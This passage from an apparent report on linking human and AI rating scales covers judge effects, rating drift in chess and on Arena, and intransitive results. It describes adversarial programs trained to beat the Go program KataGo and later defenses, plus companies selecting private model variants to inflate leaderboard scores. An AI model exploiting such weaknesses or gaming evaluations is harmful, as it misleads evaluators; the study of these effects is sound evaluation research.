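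Age affected model rankings the most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Many lower-ranked models had nearly equal ratings, so chance may account for some of these differences.

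Smaller groups provide less reliable evidence. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a later HUMAINE release to look for groups with opposite preferences. Its analysis covers 15 models, or 105 pairs, and the smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 votes, an average of at most about 13 per pair. With so few votes, chance alone could reverse many preferences.

The question that judges answer can also change the scale's unit. HUMAINE participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons when asked for an overall winner, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. HUMAINE's rating model treats ties as a separate outcome, but on a scale that counts them as half a win, a model that wins 76% of the decisive votes on both questions would lead by about 176 points on the overall question and 64 on trust.

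Groups don't always disagree. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that people tended to prefer answers with a less human-like tone, and that race, gender and age did not explain this preference. HUMAINE shows that different groups can rank AI models differently, but it included no human-written answers, so it doesn't show whether groups would place the human baseline differently.

### Remedies and their limits

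The simplest precaution is to use the same mixed panel of judges for every comparison, within and between the pools, so that a difference between panels is not mistaken for a difference between people and AI. The scale still depends on the mix of judges. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which model families were on the panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes, relative to a balanced panel. Mixing AI judges also does not remove a preference they all share, so a link to human ratings needs human judges too.

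Blinding removes the effect of labels, but judges may still recognize whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, blinded clinicians did so for messages more often than chance. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading AI models can do so from a single text. Blinding also doesn't remove a judge's preference for human or AI style.

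Evaluators can try to remove style effects by adding them to the rating model. For length, with Lᵢ and Lⱼ as the two word counts, the expected gap becomes

Rᵢ − Rⱼ + β × log₂(Lᵢ / Lⱼ)

where β is the number of points that judges award for each doubling. The AI answers in the diabetes study were about 1.54 doublings longer than the clinicians'. If β were 60, length would explain 92 points of the AI's lead, and if it were 120, 184 points.

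Estimating β is difficult. If nearly all the AI answers are long and nearly all the human ones short, human-AI comparisons can't separate the effect of length from that of authorship. Votes comparing AI models with each other can provide an estimate, but only if judges reward length equally in human writing. Sometimes a longer answer deserves to win because it is more complete, and correcting for length would then remove a real difference in quality. Controlling for measured features can also fail to remove the bias. Awuni and colleagues found a family preference that controls for length and general style did not reduce.

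Another remedy is to calibrate AI judges to human votes. In Kargi and Salinas' method, the judge scores both answers on six criteria, and s is the average difference in score. The method records σ(β × s) instead of a full win, with β now fitted to human votes. With β at 0.5, a one-point difference counts as 0.62 of a win and a six-point difference as 0.95. Across eight judges and 55 models, calibration reduced the average error from 45.9 Elo points to 17.9 and hardly changed the models' order. Ranges meant to contain a new model's human-vote rating 90% of the time were typically 74 to 143 points wide, depending on the judge.

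This corrects the unit among AI models, but it can't correct a preference for AI over human work. All 55 contestants were AI models, and the formula has no term for whether a person or an AI wrote an answer. An evaluator could add a term that applies only when a model is compared with a person, but estimating it would require bridge comparisons with human judges.

AI votes can reduce the number of human votes needed for such a correction, but only if the two usually agree. Suppose the evaluator takes the AI judge's win rate on a large set of comparisons, then adds the average difference between human and AI votes on a smaller set. Each difference is 0 when the votes agree and 1 or −1 when they don't, so its variance is at most the rate of disagreement. A human vote in an even match has a variance of 0.25, so the AI votes help once agreement passes about 75%. At 90% agreement, 120 human votes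 would be as informative as 300 without the AI judge. In Kargi and Salinas' data, AI judges and people agreed on 72% to 78% of the comparisons in which both chose a winner, so this simple correction would save few human votes or none.

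## Rating drift over time

A link describes two rating pools as they were when someone collected the data for it. If either pool changes later, the link can become wrong. English chess players saw this happen overnight in 2024. The English Chess Federation (ECF) publishes its own ratings, which had long followed FIDE's in a roughly straight line. On March 1, FIDE raised nearly all of its ratings below 2,000. de Coverly (2024), a member of an English chess forum, quoted a new conversion from the federation's ratings manager, for ECF ratings up to 1,750:

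FIDE rating = 0.6 × ECF rating + 700

An ECF rating of 1,500 now converts to a FIDE rating of 1,600. Undoing FIDE's change gives 1,333 for the day before, so anyone who kept using the old conversion would have underestimated the FIDE rating by 267 points. Neither the players' strength nor the ECF scale had changed.

*Rating drift* is a change over time in the strength that a given rating represents. It is easy to confuse with a real change in the contestants' strength.

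| What changed | Example | Effect on an existing link |
|---|---|---|
| A contestant | Nora improves | None, unless she is an anchor |
| The scale | FIDE adds points to low ratings | The offset, the unit or both need correcting |
| The tasks or judges | A website gets more coding questions | The pool measures something different, so the link may need new data |

Ratings computed within a pool often can't show which of these happened. If every player improves equally, their win rates against each other stay the same, and so do their ratings.

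### How points enter and leave a human pool

When all players have the same K, Elo's update only moves points from one player to another, so the pool's total changes only when someone joins or leaves. Suppose four equally good players are all rated 1,500, and a beginner joins with an accurate rating of 1,200. Once the beginner learns to play as well as the others, the five ratings move toward their average of 1,440. If the beginner then retires at 1,440, the other four are left with ratings about 60 points lower than before, even though their skill hasn't changed.

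| Stage | Beginner | Each of the other four | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the beginner joins | – | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| On joining | 1,200 | 1,500 | 7,200 |
| After improving and playing many games | 1,440 | 1,440 | 7,200 |
| After retiring | – | 1,440 | 5,760 |

The beginner brought in 1,200 points and left with 1,440. The other four play as well as before, but their ratings are 60 points lower, which is *deflation*. An AI model that was their equal at the start would still convert to 1,500 under the old link, so it would now seem 60 points better than the four. A newcomer who started at 1,800 but played no better than the others would leave all five players at 1,560, which is *inflation*.

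Federations can offset deflation by giving young players a larger K. A junior with a K of 40 who beats an adult with a K of 20 gains twice as many points as the adult loses, so the total number of points grows. But this adds no points when two improving juniors with the same K play each other. Chess Scotland's system therefore gives points to both players when two equally rated juniors draw.

The ratings of a group that rarely plays outsiders can drift without anyone noticing. In *CSE702 Week 3*, his course notes at the University at Buffalo, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan points out that everyone in an isolated region could be underrated by 200 points and the ratings would still predict games within the region correctly. According to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*, the chess official Otto Milvang found a huge rating difference between players in India and Germany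 and said it was impossible to tell whether the difference was real or artificial.

### FIDE's 2024 adjustment

FIDE made its change because rating gaps had become too wide. Its consultant Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, found that players with a 200-point lead had scored 68% over the previous five years instead of the expected 76%. Players rated near 1,000 and near 2,000 performed less than 600 points apart against opponents rated near 1,400. Across that range, differences in performance were about 60% of the differences in rating.

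Sonas attributed the deflation to the formula used to calculate new players' first ratings. It produced ratings that were too extreme in both directions, so players who started very low usually gained points at once and players who started very high lost them. Between 2010 and 2013 these errors roughly canceled out. Later, far more newcomers started low, most often between 1,000 and 1,199, and took points from established players. The established players then became underrated and took points from their own opponents. The number of players rated 2,200 or higher stayed between about 20,000 and 21,000 from 2010 on, even though the rating list was growing quickly. Sonas took this as a sign that deflation had reached the top players.

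For everyone rated between 1,000 and 2,000, FIDE applied this formula:

new rating = old rating + 0.4 × (2,000 − old rating)

FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) announced that a rating of 1,000 would become 1,400 and a rating of 1,500 would become 1,700. It also announced a minimum rating of 1,400 and a new calculation for first ratings. The calculation includes two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1,800, which pull extreme first ratings toward the middle. In Sonas's simulation, the full set of changes removed about two thirds of the gap between expected and actual scores.

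FIDE's March 2024 adjustment changed both the unit and the offset of ratings below 2,000. A 100-point gap in that range shrank to 60 points, while gaps above 2,000 stayed the same. If a straight line linked an AI scale to FIDE's before the adjustment, no single line could link them afterward.

Milvang argued that FIDE still had no mechanism to prevent further deflation. The update rule has also kept changing. FIDE has long capped the rating gap used in the calculation, normally at 400 points, which protects favorites from losing many points after a single draw. In October 2025, it removed the cap for players rated 2,650 or higher, according to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025). One critic quoted in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* counted four versions of the rule in four years for a player rated 2,700.

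### Chess moves as an outside yardstick

Sonas's win rates show that rating gaps were too wide, but they can't show whether a 2,500-rated player today is as strong as one in 1980, because the two never played each other. Regan instead uses a strong chess engine to compare their moves, measuring how often each player chose the engine's top-ranked move and how much each move worsened the player's position. If players with the same rating make equally good moves in both periods, the scale has not drifted.

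Regan's work up to about 2015 found that top chess ratings had been very stable since the late 1970s, at least in Europe, where most of the recorded games come from. His analysis of the moves did not support many chess fans' belief that these ratings had inflated by about 150 points. Sonas's warning about deflation at the top mostly concerns later years, so it is compatible with Regan's finding.

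The evidence from move quality is less clear for lower ratings. Regan expects move quality to rise in a straight line with rating. In games from 2010 to 2019, one measure, the share of moves that were among the engine's top three and lost at most half a pawn, bent sharply near a rating of 2,000, and Sonas's formula straightened it almost exactly. But the average loss per move, scaled for how lopsided the position was, already followed a straight line, and the formula worsened the fit, reducing the share of variation that a line could explain from 98.6% to 95.8%. Regan still supported the full adjustment. These measures need not follow a straight line, so they are better evidence of drift between two dates than of the correct unit at one date.

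Regan checked the new ratings in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 2+*. In late 2024, the graph of scaled loss was curved in a way that suggested FIDE had raised the lowest ratings too far. For games from Chess.com's weekly tournaments for titled players, the graph was curved when Regan used the players' FIDE ratings and straight when he used their Chess.com ratings. Both graphs used the same moves, so the curve came from FIDE's scale. By January 2025 the curve had disappeared, and Regan judged the adjustment to be in good order, apart from doubts about the minimum rating of 1,400.

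Move quality can also change because the task changes. In *Are antichess ratings deflating?*, plentifulnoodles studied a Lichess variant in which players try to lose all their pieces. Between 2018 and early 2020, players rated 2,000 and 2,200 made steadily better moves, which suggests deflation. Their moves got worse after Lichess introduced hourly tournaments in April 2020. Many of these gave each player only one or two minutes, and people make more mistakes when they are rushed. The study ends in May 2021 because Lichess changed its analysis engine, so later measurements would not have been comparable.

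### New questions and new voters on AI leaderboards

John Kominek, an engine tester, argues in De Billoëz's thread that inflation doesn't apply to engine lists because they fit all results at once. In a joint fit, players don't bring points in when they join or take them away when they retire. Most AI leaderboards also fit all results at once, but their ratings can still drift when the questions, voters or set of models changes.

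The questions on Arena have changed a great deal. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the share written in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the site had begun turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. The votes from these comparisons involve longer and harder questions and more coding. Voters also favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the chat, so Arena added terms to its rating model to correct for both biases.

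*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that Arena voters also became more demanding, even toward models that had stayed the same. The study lacked the text of the questions, so it could not compare votes on identical questions. Its data also could not show whether voters had raised their standards or were just checking answers more closely.

Voters who become pickier could change the unit of the rating scale. If they vote "both are bad" more often and the leaderboard counts these votes as ties, the gaps between models' ratings shrink, as they do with the extra ties on HUMAINE's question about trust.

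Small changes in the data can also reorder the top of a leaderboard without any drift. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes can be enough. A change in rank is therefore weak evidence that a model or the scale has changed.

### When old models retire and the questions change

Comparing two models through shared opponents works only if the results against those opponents come from similar questions. Suppose an old model, Elm, met another model, Fir, only when visitors mostly asked for help with writing, and Elm was then retired. If a new model, Gorse, has met Fir only on coding questions, their results against Fir are not a sound basis for comparing Elm with Gorse.

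| Questions | Elm's true lead over Fir | Gorse's true lead over Fir |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 100 | 50 |
| Coding | 200 | 150 |

Elm is 50 points better than Gorse at both writing and coding. But the leaderboard has only Elm's writing results and Gorse's coding results, so it puts Elm 100 points above Fir and Gorse 150 points above Fir, which makes Gorse look 50 points better than Elm. More votes between Gorse and Fir would make this estimate more precise but not correct it. Giving some votes more weight can't correct it either, because there are no coding votes for Elm.

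*The Leaderboard Illusion* demonstrates the effect by simulating 2,000 battles among four models, with the main task changing partway through. Retiring one model halfway changed the final ranking. The change in task was drastic, cutting one model's chance of beating another from 90% to 20%, a swing of more than 600 rating points. The simulation therefore shows that the ranking can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how far off Arena's ratings were.

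The conditions for such errors existed on Arena. The study found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by April 2025, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models and almost 90% of open ones.

### Private variants and shares of the data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that Arena let companies test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only one score. Researchers at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, led the study. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google, mostly by asking the anonymous models who had made them.

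Choosing the highest of several scores exaggerates a model's strength because the winner has usually been lucky. With 3,000 evenly matched votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 identical entries would be rated about 14 points too high on average. This is close to the 11 points that Arena reported in its reply to the study.

The study's own simulation gave a much larger effect, but the study reports it inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from 20. Arena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the gain depends entirely on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose. For gains that large, the versions' scores would need a standard deviation of roughly 27 to 65 points, so most of the variation would have to come from real differences between the versions.

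The study entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap is consistent with chance. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. If that gap is real, Arena's voters do prefer the higher-scoring version, and Arena says that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. But a company that selects versions by their Arena scores will tend to pick the ones whose strengths show up most on Arena. Converting those versions' Arena ratings to another scale would then overrate them, even if the Arena ratings were perfectly accurate.

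Training on Arena's data can have the same effect. The study estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data, OpenAI 20.4%, and 83 open-weight models together 29.7%. On their busiest days, individual Google and OpenAI models took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a small startup.

To estimate how much this data helps, the researchers trained a small model on different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against a Llama model from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test built from Arena questions, a gain of about 204 Elo points. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena objected that the test built from its questions uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with real voters.

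### Arena's reply and later changes

Arena denied favoring large companies. It said any developer could test private versions and its policy had been public since March 2024. It also put open models' share of the data at 40.9% and objected to a figure of 8.8%. That disagreement is mostly about which models count as open, because the study lists open-weight models (29.7%) separately from fully open-source ones (8.9%), and together they make up 38.6%. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address companies' ability to hide their lower scores.

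Arena has since changed several of its practices. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to battles involving frequently sampled models. In September 2025 it started marking scores from private testing as "preliminary" until the model had collected enough votes after release. New votes reduce how much luck inflates a selected score, but only gradually if the old votes still count. For example, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce a 14-point error to about 8 points.

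Arena promises a public list of retired models in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026. It still lets companies test several private versions and publish only the one they release. If a model appears on Arena before its official release, the company must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. This rule addresses a problem from April 2025, when the score for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came from a version that Meta had customized to appeal to voters. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

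### Anchors that change

A link can also fail because an anchor has changed. Companies can alter a model they host without changing its name. If a company weakens a model by 60 points after half of its votes are in, a joint fit will give both versions a single rating, about 30 points too low for the old version and 30 too high for the new one.

Arena's changelog shows several ways in which the model or scores listed under a name can change. In March 2026, the name "grok-imagine-image" passed to a newer version, and the old version got a name with a date in it. In July, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast since the start of that month, without giving a reason. In August, it replaced two image models' scores, which came from versions run on another company's servers, with scores from the developer's own service.

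mayerwin, in *Arena AI Model ELO History*, charts models' scores over time in the hope of exposing hidden changes. A falling score is only a hint, because new questions or voters could also cause it. Arena also tests models through developers' programming interfaces, so the chart can't reveal changes that affect only the consumer apps.

Human anchors change too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many chess players kept improving but had few official tournaments to play in, so their ratings fell behind their strength. Regan calls this "pandemic lag" and corrects for it. Professionals may also learn from AI systems or use them on the job. GDPval's human work dates from 2025 or earlier, so a model that beats it might not beat what the same professionals would produce today.

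Collecting new human work doesn't fully solve the problem, because some of it may come from AI. Suppose a model beats unaided professionals 80% of the time, a lead of 241 points. If 30% of the new "human" work is the same model's output, the model will win about half of those comparisons. Its overall win rate drops to 71% and its lead to 156 points, although neither the model nor the unaided professionals have changed. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the baseline is people working alone or people working with AI, and keep the two kinds of work separate.

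### Ways to detect and limit drift

Models with downloadable weights are the most dependable anchors, because an evaluator can run exactly the same model years later. The Swedish computer-chess association similarly kept its rating list continuous when it upgraded its test computers by having the old and new ones play each other. But a fixed model can still do better or worse against other models when the questions change, and its results become lopsided and less informative as newer models improve.

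Stored answers are better for detecting changes in the judges. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* suggests asking the same people to rate stored answers at intervals. If 1,000 judges compare the same two closely matched answers in two separate years, a change in the win rate of about 4.5 percentage points, or 31 Elo points, is unlikely to be due to chance. This method only measures how judges rate old answers to old questions, so an evaluator also needs to add new questions.

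Using several anchors helps identify one that has changed, because its rating will move relative to the others. In November 2026, Arena began tying scores on its leaderboard for AI agents to a group of established models, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. This stops a model's score from falling just because stronger models have joined. The method does not link the scores to people, and it would not reveal a change that affected all the anchors equally. Adopting a new reference value, as GDPval-AA did, makes old links invalid unless the operator publishes a conversion.

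Repeating the bridge comparisons is the most direct way to check the link between human and AI ratings, but it takes a lot of data. With 300 evenly matched comparisons on each of two dates, the standard error of the change in the offset is about 28 points, so a drift of 50 points could easily go unnoticed. Reducing that standard error to 10 points would take about 2,400 comparisons on each date.

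Dynamic Bradley-Terry models keep the usual formula but let each contestant's strength change over time. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) traces the idea to a 1994 model of sports results, and *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) describes its role in the Glicko rating system. One way to estimate strengths at a given date is to give more weight to results from around that date. A time window that is too short may contain too few comparisons to connect the contestants, while one that is too long averages away real changes. In *Dynamic Ranking with the BTL Model* (2021), Karlé and Tyagi use data from neighboring dates, assuming that win probabilities change smoothly. That assumption is reasonable for a soccer team but not for an AI model that its developer replaces overnight, because the win probabilities can then change abruptly.

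These models can track how contestants move relative to each other, but they can't detect a change that all contestants share, because only differences in strength affect the results. To detect a shared change, an evaluator has to hold something constant, such as the strength of a model with fixed weights. An evaluator can't hold a person's ability constant, but can store people's finished work and keep its ratings constant, provided the judges' standards have not changed.

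## Intransitive results and their effect on a link

A link can be wrong even if neither pool has changed since the link was measured. Converting ratings between pools assumes that a contestant who beats a strong opponent will also beat a weaker one. This assumption fails under *intransitivity*, a pattern in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. No set of ratings can reproduce such a cycle, because A would have to be rated above itself.

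The Bradley-Terry model also requires gaps to add up, which is why a chain of opponents can link two pools. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, call results *transitive* if they form a consistent order and *additive* if the gaps also add up, so results can be transitive without being additive.

### What a fit does with inconsistent results

Suppose three AI models, Hazel, Ivy and Juniper, meet equally often. The table shows two patterns of results, a cycle and a consistent order whose gaps don't add up. The second follows an example from Bertrand and colleagues.

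| Pairing | Cycle: actual | Cycle: fitted | Consistent order: actual | Consistent order: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel beats Ivy | 80% | 60% | 55% | 39% |
| Ivy beats Juniper | 70% | 50% | 95% | 79% |
| Hazel beats Juniper | 40% | 60% | 55% | 71% |

In the cycle, the fit rates Hazel 70 points above the other two, which tie. It therefore predicts that Hazel will usually beat Juniper, although Hazel usually loses to Juniper. In the second pattern, Hazel narrowly beats both opponents, but the fit rates Ivy 77 points above Hazel. When everyone plays the same schedule, a Bradley-Terry fit orders contestants by total wins, and Ivy beats Juniper so often that it has the highest total.

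The fitted gaps also depend on which contestants play each other. If Hazel and Juniper never met, the fit would add Hazel's 241-point lead over Ivy to Ivy's 147-point lead over Juniper and put Hazel 388 points above Juniper. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that near-copies of a contestant can distort ratings. With ten identical copies of Ivy in the pool, all playing each other and everyone else, Hazel's lead over Juniper would grow from 70 points to about 306. AI leaderboards often contain many versions of one model, so this could happen unintentionally.

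An offset between pools is inferred from particular pairings. If the results of comparisons between the pools are inconsistent, the offset depends on which contestants the organizer chose to compare.

### A Go program, a specialist and an amateur

The clearest example comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs only to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The best of these programs won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 *visits* per move, a measure of how far it searches ahead. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at this setting. With 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

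The specialist is a poor Go player by any other measure. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a beginner's level.

In these results, KataGo, the specialist and an ordinary amateur form a cycle, so the two possible links to human ratings lead to opposite conclusions. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's human rating through a chain of other strong programs, the last of which had beaten professionals. They estimated that KataGo with only 512 visits would be rated about 4,500, on a scale where the highest-rated person was at 3,845.

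The other route goes through the specialist. The researchers' method for converting Go ranks puts a 17-kyu player at roughly 770 on this scale, if each kyu grade is worth 100 European rating points. The specialist's 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies a lead of 623 points, so KataGo would be rated about 150, far below a beginner. The exact figure is unreliable because the conversion covers such a wide range, but no plausible correction would make the two routes give the same rating.

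Combining all the results in one fit would not help. Suppose KataGo always beats the amateur, the amateur always beats the specialist, and each pair plays equally often. The fit would put all three within 13 points of each other and predict nearly even matches, even though every pairing is one-sided.

People can also become specialists. A Go expert on the research team studied the specialist's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, the strongest bot available on the server at the time. The expert also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, worth about 2,070 points at the rate of 230 per stone implied by DeepMind's AlphaGo paper. A link based on the expert's games would place KataGo well below the expert, while a link based on an equally rated person who had not studied the specialist's games would place KataGo far above that person. The two people's ratings against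 other humans would not show which of them had studied those games.

Cycles can occur among programs alone. An earlier specialist won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the newest KataGo network playing without search, but only about 22% against an older, weaker network. After a small change to the newest network, this specialist lost all 1,600 games against it. The change hardly affected KataGo's ordinary strength: the changed network scored 45.6% against the original, a difference of about 31 points. If the specialist had been the anchor, the change would have moved the link by well over 1,000 points.

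### Attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo's developer began adding positions from such games to its training in December 2022. The original specialist soon stopped winning, but further training produced new specialists that won. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the later versions of KataGo and tried two defenses of their own. They trained KataGo and its specialists against each other for nine rounds, and they built a new Go program on a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network.

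| Go program | Visits per move | Specialist's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row uses a specialist trained against that program or a closely related one, so the rates don't measure one opponent's progress. They show that retraining made wins harder. Another new specialist won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

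Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed specialist is easy compared with finding a new one. This limits what a test with known opponents can establish, because a program may beat every specialist in an evaluator's collection and still lose to one trained later.

The same caution applies to tests of a link. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before them. An evaluator who checked its results for consistency in 2021 would probably have found nothing wrong. Its human rating would also have predicted its games against ordinary players well, and it still does. The rating fails only when the opponent has prepared specifically for KataGo. If bots punish chess mistakes that people miss, as suggested earlier, that is a milder inconsistency of the same kind.

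### Telling real cycles from chance

Most apparent cycles are less extreme, and many are only noise. Suppose three models are equally good and each pair receives an odd number of votes. Two of the eight equally likely combinations of winners are cycles, so a cycle will appear 25% of the time. If the models are instead spaced 20 points apart, with 101 votes per pair, a false cycle will still appear about 13% of the time. A leaderboard with many closely matched models will therefore contain many cycles that more votes would remove.

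Too little data can also hide a real cycle. Standard tests use the absence of a cycle as the null hypothesis, so a small study will often lack the evidence to reject it. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead uses an inconsistent order as the null hypothesis, so concluding that the order is consistent requires positive evidence. An order is consistent in this sense if, whenever i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, i also beats k at least half the time.

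With three contestants and 100 comparisons per pair, the test confirms a consistent order at the 5% level if the higher-ranked contestant wins 61 comparisons in each pairing, but not if it wins only 60 in each. In simulations with up to 15 contestants and 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, the test wrongly confirmed an order about 5% of the time in the hardest case. It never did so in 2,000 runs for a cycle in which each contestant won 60% of comparisons against the next.

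Toyoda's test requires equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, which arena leaderboards don't have. Passing it would also establish only the order, while an evaluator who wants to convert ratings needs the gaps to add up. With enough data, the second pattern in the table of Hazel, Ivy and Juniper would pass the test even though its gaps don't add up.

### How common inconsistencies are

Bertrand and colleagues looked for inconsistencies in games between people, using 4.7 million Lichess chess games between strong players and 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games. They gave each player two numbers instead of one, so the model could represent either a consistent order or a cycle. When they used only pairs of chess players with more than 80 games against each other, the fitted order was fully consistent. StarCraft looked less consistent, even with more than 200 games per pair.

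Much of the inconsistency in sparser data was probably noise, because the order among chess players became clearer as pairs played more games. But the players who met 80 times were a select group, all rated at least 2,200. The result is therefore weak evidence about games between people of very different strengths, or between people and programs.

How often cycles occur may also depend on the players' skill. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a 2020 study by Czarnecki and colleagues, which found that cycles in real games were most common at middling levels of skill and rarer at the top and bottom. That would make the strongest programs easier to link, but KataGo's losses are an exception. One possible explanation is that strong all-round players rarely form cycles with one another, but a specialist with almost no general skill can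 still beat one of them.

The amount of cyclic behavior is hard to measure. Bertrand and colleagues describe a method that Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018. It converts every win rate into log-odds and averages them to get a transitive strength for each contestant. The cyclic part is whatever those strengths don't explain. For Hazel, Ivy and Juniper, it comes to 153 points per pairing in the real cycle and 171 in the consistent order. A large "cyclic" part can therefore appear without any cycle, simply because the gap between the first and third contestants doesn't equal the sum of the two gaps between neighbors. Bertrand and colleagues avoid this by not requiring the transitive part to follow the Elo formula.

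Xu and colleagues tested AI judges on answers from 20 language models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models' answers formed a cycle for 4% to 8.5% of instructions, with the highest rate when the three models were similar in strength. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles for 21% to 23% of instructions, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. For more than 96% of instructions, its choice between at least one pair of answers depended on their order, so it was often responding to position instead of quality. Both judges are old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

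When the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models, but the rating gaps between models were still not quite consistent. GPT-4-Turbo, as a contestant, tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should then have won 68% as well, but it won 72%, a difference of 33 Elo points.

Small discrepancies like this can reorder a leaderboard that compares every model with one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Comparing all the models with each other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results gave a ranking closer to Arena's. This matters for human baselines because tests of paid work often use the human work as a fixed opponent. Such a test can measure how often each model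 beats that work, but ranking the models by those win rates may give a different order from comparing them directly.

*ELSPR* (2025) proposes removing cyclic preferences from AI judges' training data, which would not by itself remove a preference for AI work.

Human votes can form cycles even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank the model Hazel first, Ivy second and Juniper third, another third rank them Ivy, Juniper, Hazel, and the rest rank them Juniper, Hazel, Ivy. Hazel then beats Ivy, Ivy beats Juniper, and Juniper beats Hazel, each with two thirds of the votes. Xu and colleagues use Arena's human ranking as their reference, but acknowledge that human preferences may be intransitive too.

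### When one scale is good enough

The case for a single scale is that most of these effects are small compared with differences in strength. Chess players with many games against each other form a consistent order, and the 20 language models showed no cycles in their average results. A discrepancy of 33 points is also smaller than the error in many of the links described so far. A model with more parameters per contestant can fit noise. Bertrand and colleagues found that predictions on randomly generated games got worse as they added parameters.

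But most of that evidence comes from within one pool, and cycles can be counted only among items that have been compared with each other. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studies what AI models choose to work on, compares 200 questions in 20 separate groups of ten. Only 2,400 of the 1.3 million possible sets of three questions lie within a group, so counting cycles could not reveal an inconsistency between groups. An evaluator linking people and models therefore has to test the link directly, and there are three useful ways to do it.

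One test is to hold out some pairs of people and models, fit the ratings without them, and predict their results. The evaluator should remove every comparison between a chosen pair, because any left in would reveal information about the result being predicted. Bertrand and colleagues held out 20% of pairs in simulated games that mixed Elo-style results with cycles. Elo's typical error was about 10 percentage points when a quarter of the mixture was cyclic, 19 when half was, and 28 in a pure cycle. Their model, which used four numbers per contestant, reduced the first two errors to about 3 and 5 points.

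Those simulations used exact win rates. With only 25 comparisons per pair, chance produces a typical error of about 10 points, as large as the error from the quarter-cyclic mixture. With 400 comparisons per pair, the typical error from chance falls to about 2.5 points, and the inconsistency would be noticeable.

Another test extends the earlier check on Alder, Nora and Omar to every triangle of contestants that crosses the bridge. If sᵢⱼ is the log-odds that i beats j, estimated from their direct comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model requires

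s₁₂ + s₂₃ + s₃₁ = 0

With 100 evenly matched comparisons on each side of the triangle, the sum has a standard error of about 60 Elo points, so only a discrepancy of about 118 points or more would be significant. Reducing the standard error to 25 points takes about 580 comparisons on each side. An evaluator who checks many triangles also has to allow for false alarms, because twenty contestants form 1,140 triangles and about 57 of them would fail a 5% test by chance.

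The third test is to re-estimate the link with each anchor left out in turn, a strict check of population invariance. Wang and colleagues, whose study provides data for an example, wanted a human rating for a version of AlphaZero that had never played a person. They knew how it compared with two older programs, GnuGo and Pachi, and could estimate those programs' human ranks.

| Anchor | AlphaZero's rating on the human scale |
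|---|---|
| GnuGo | 3,174 |
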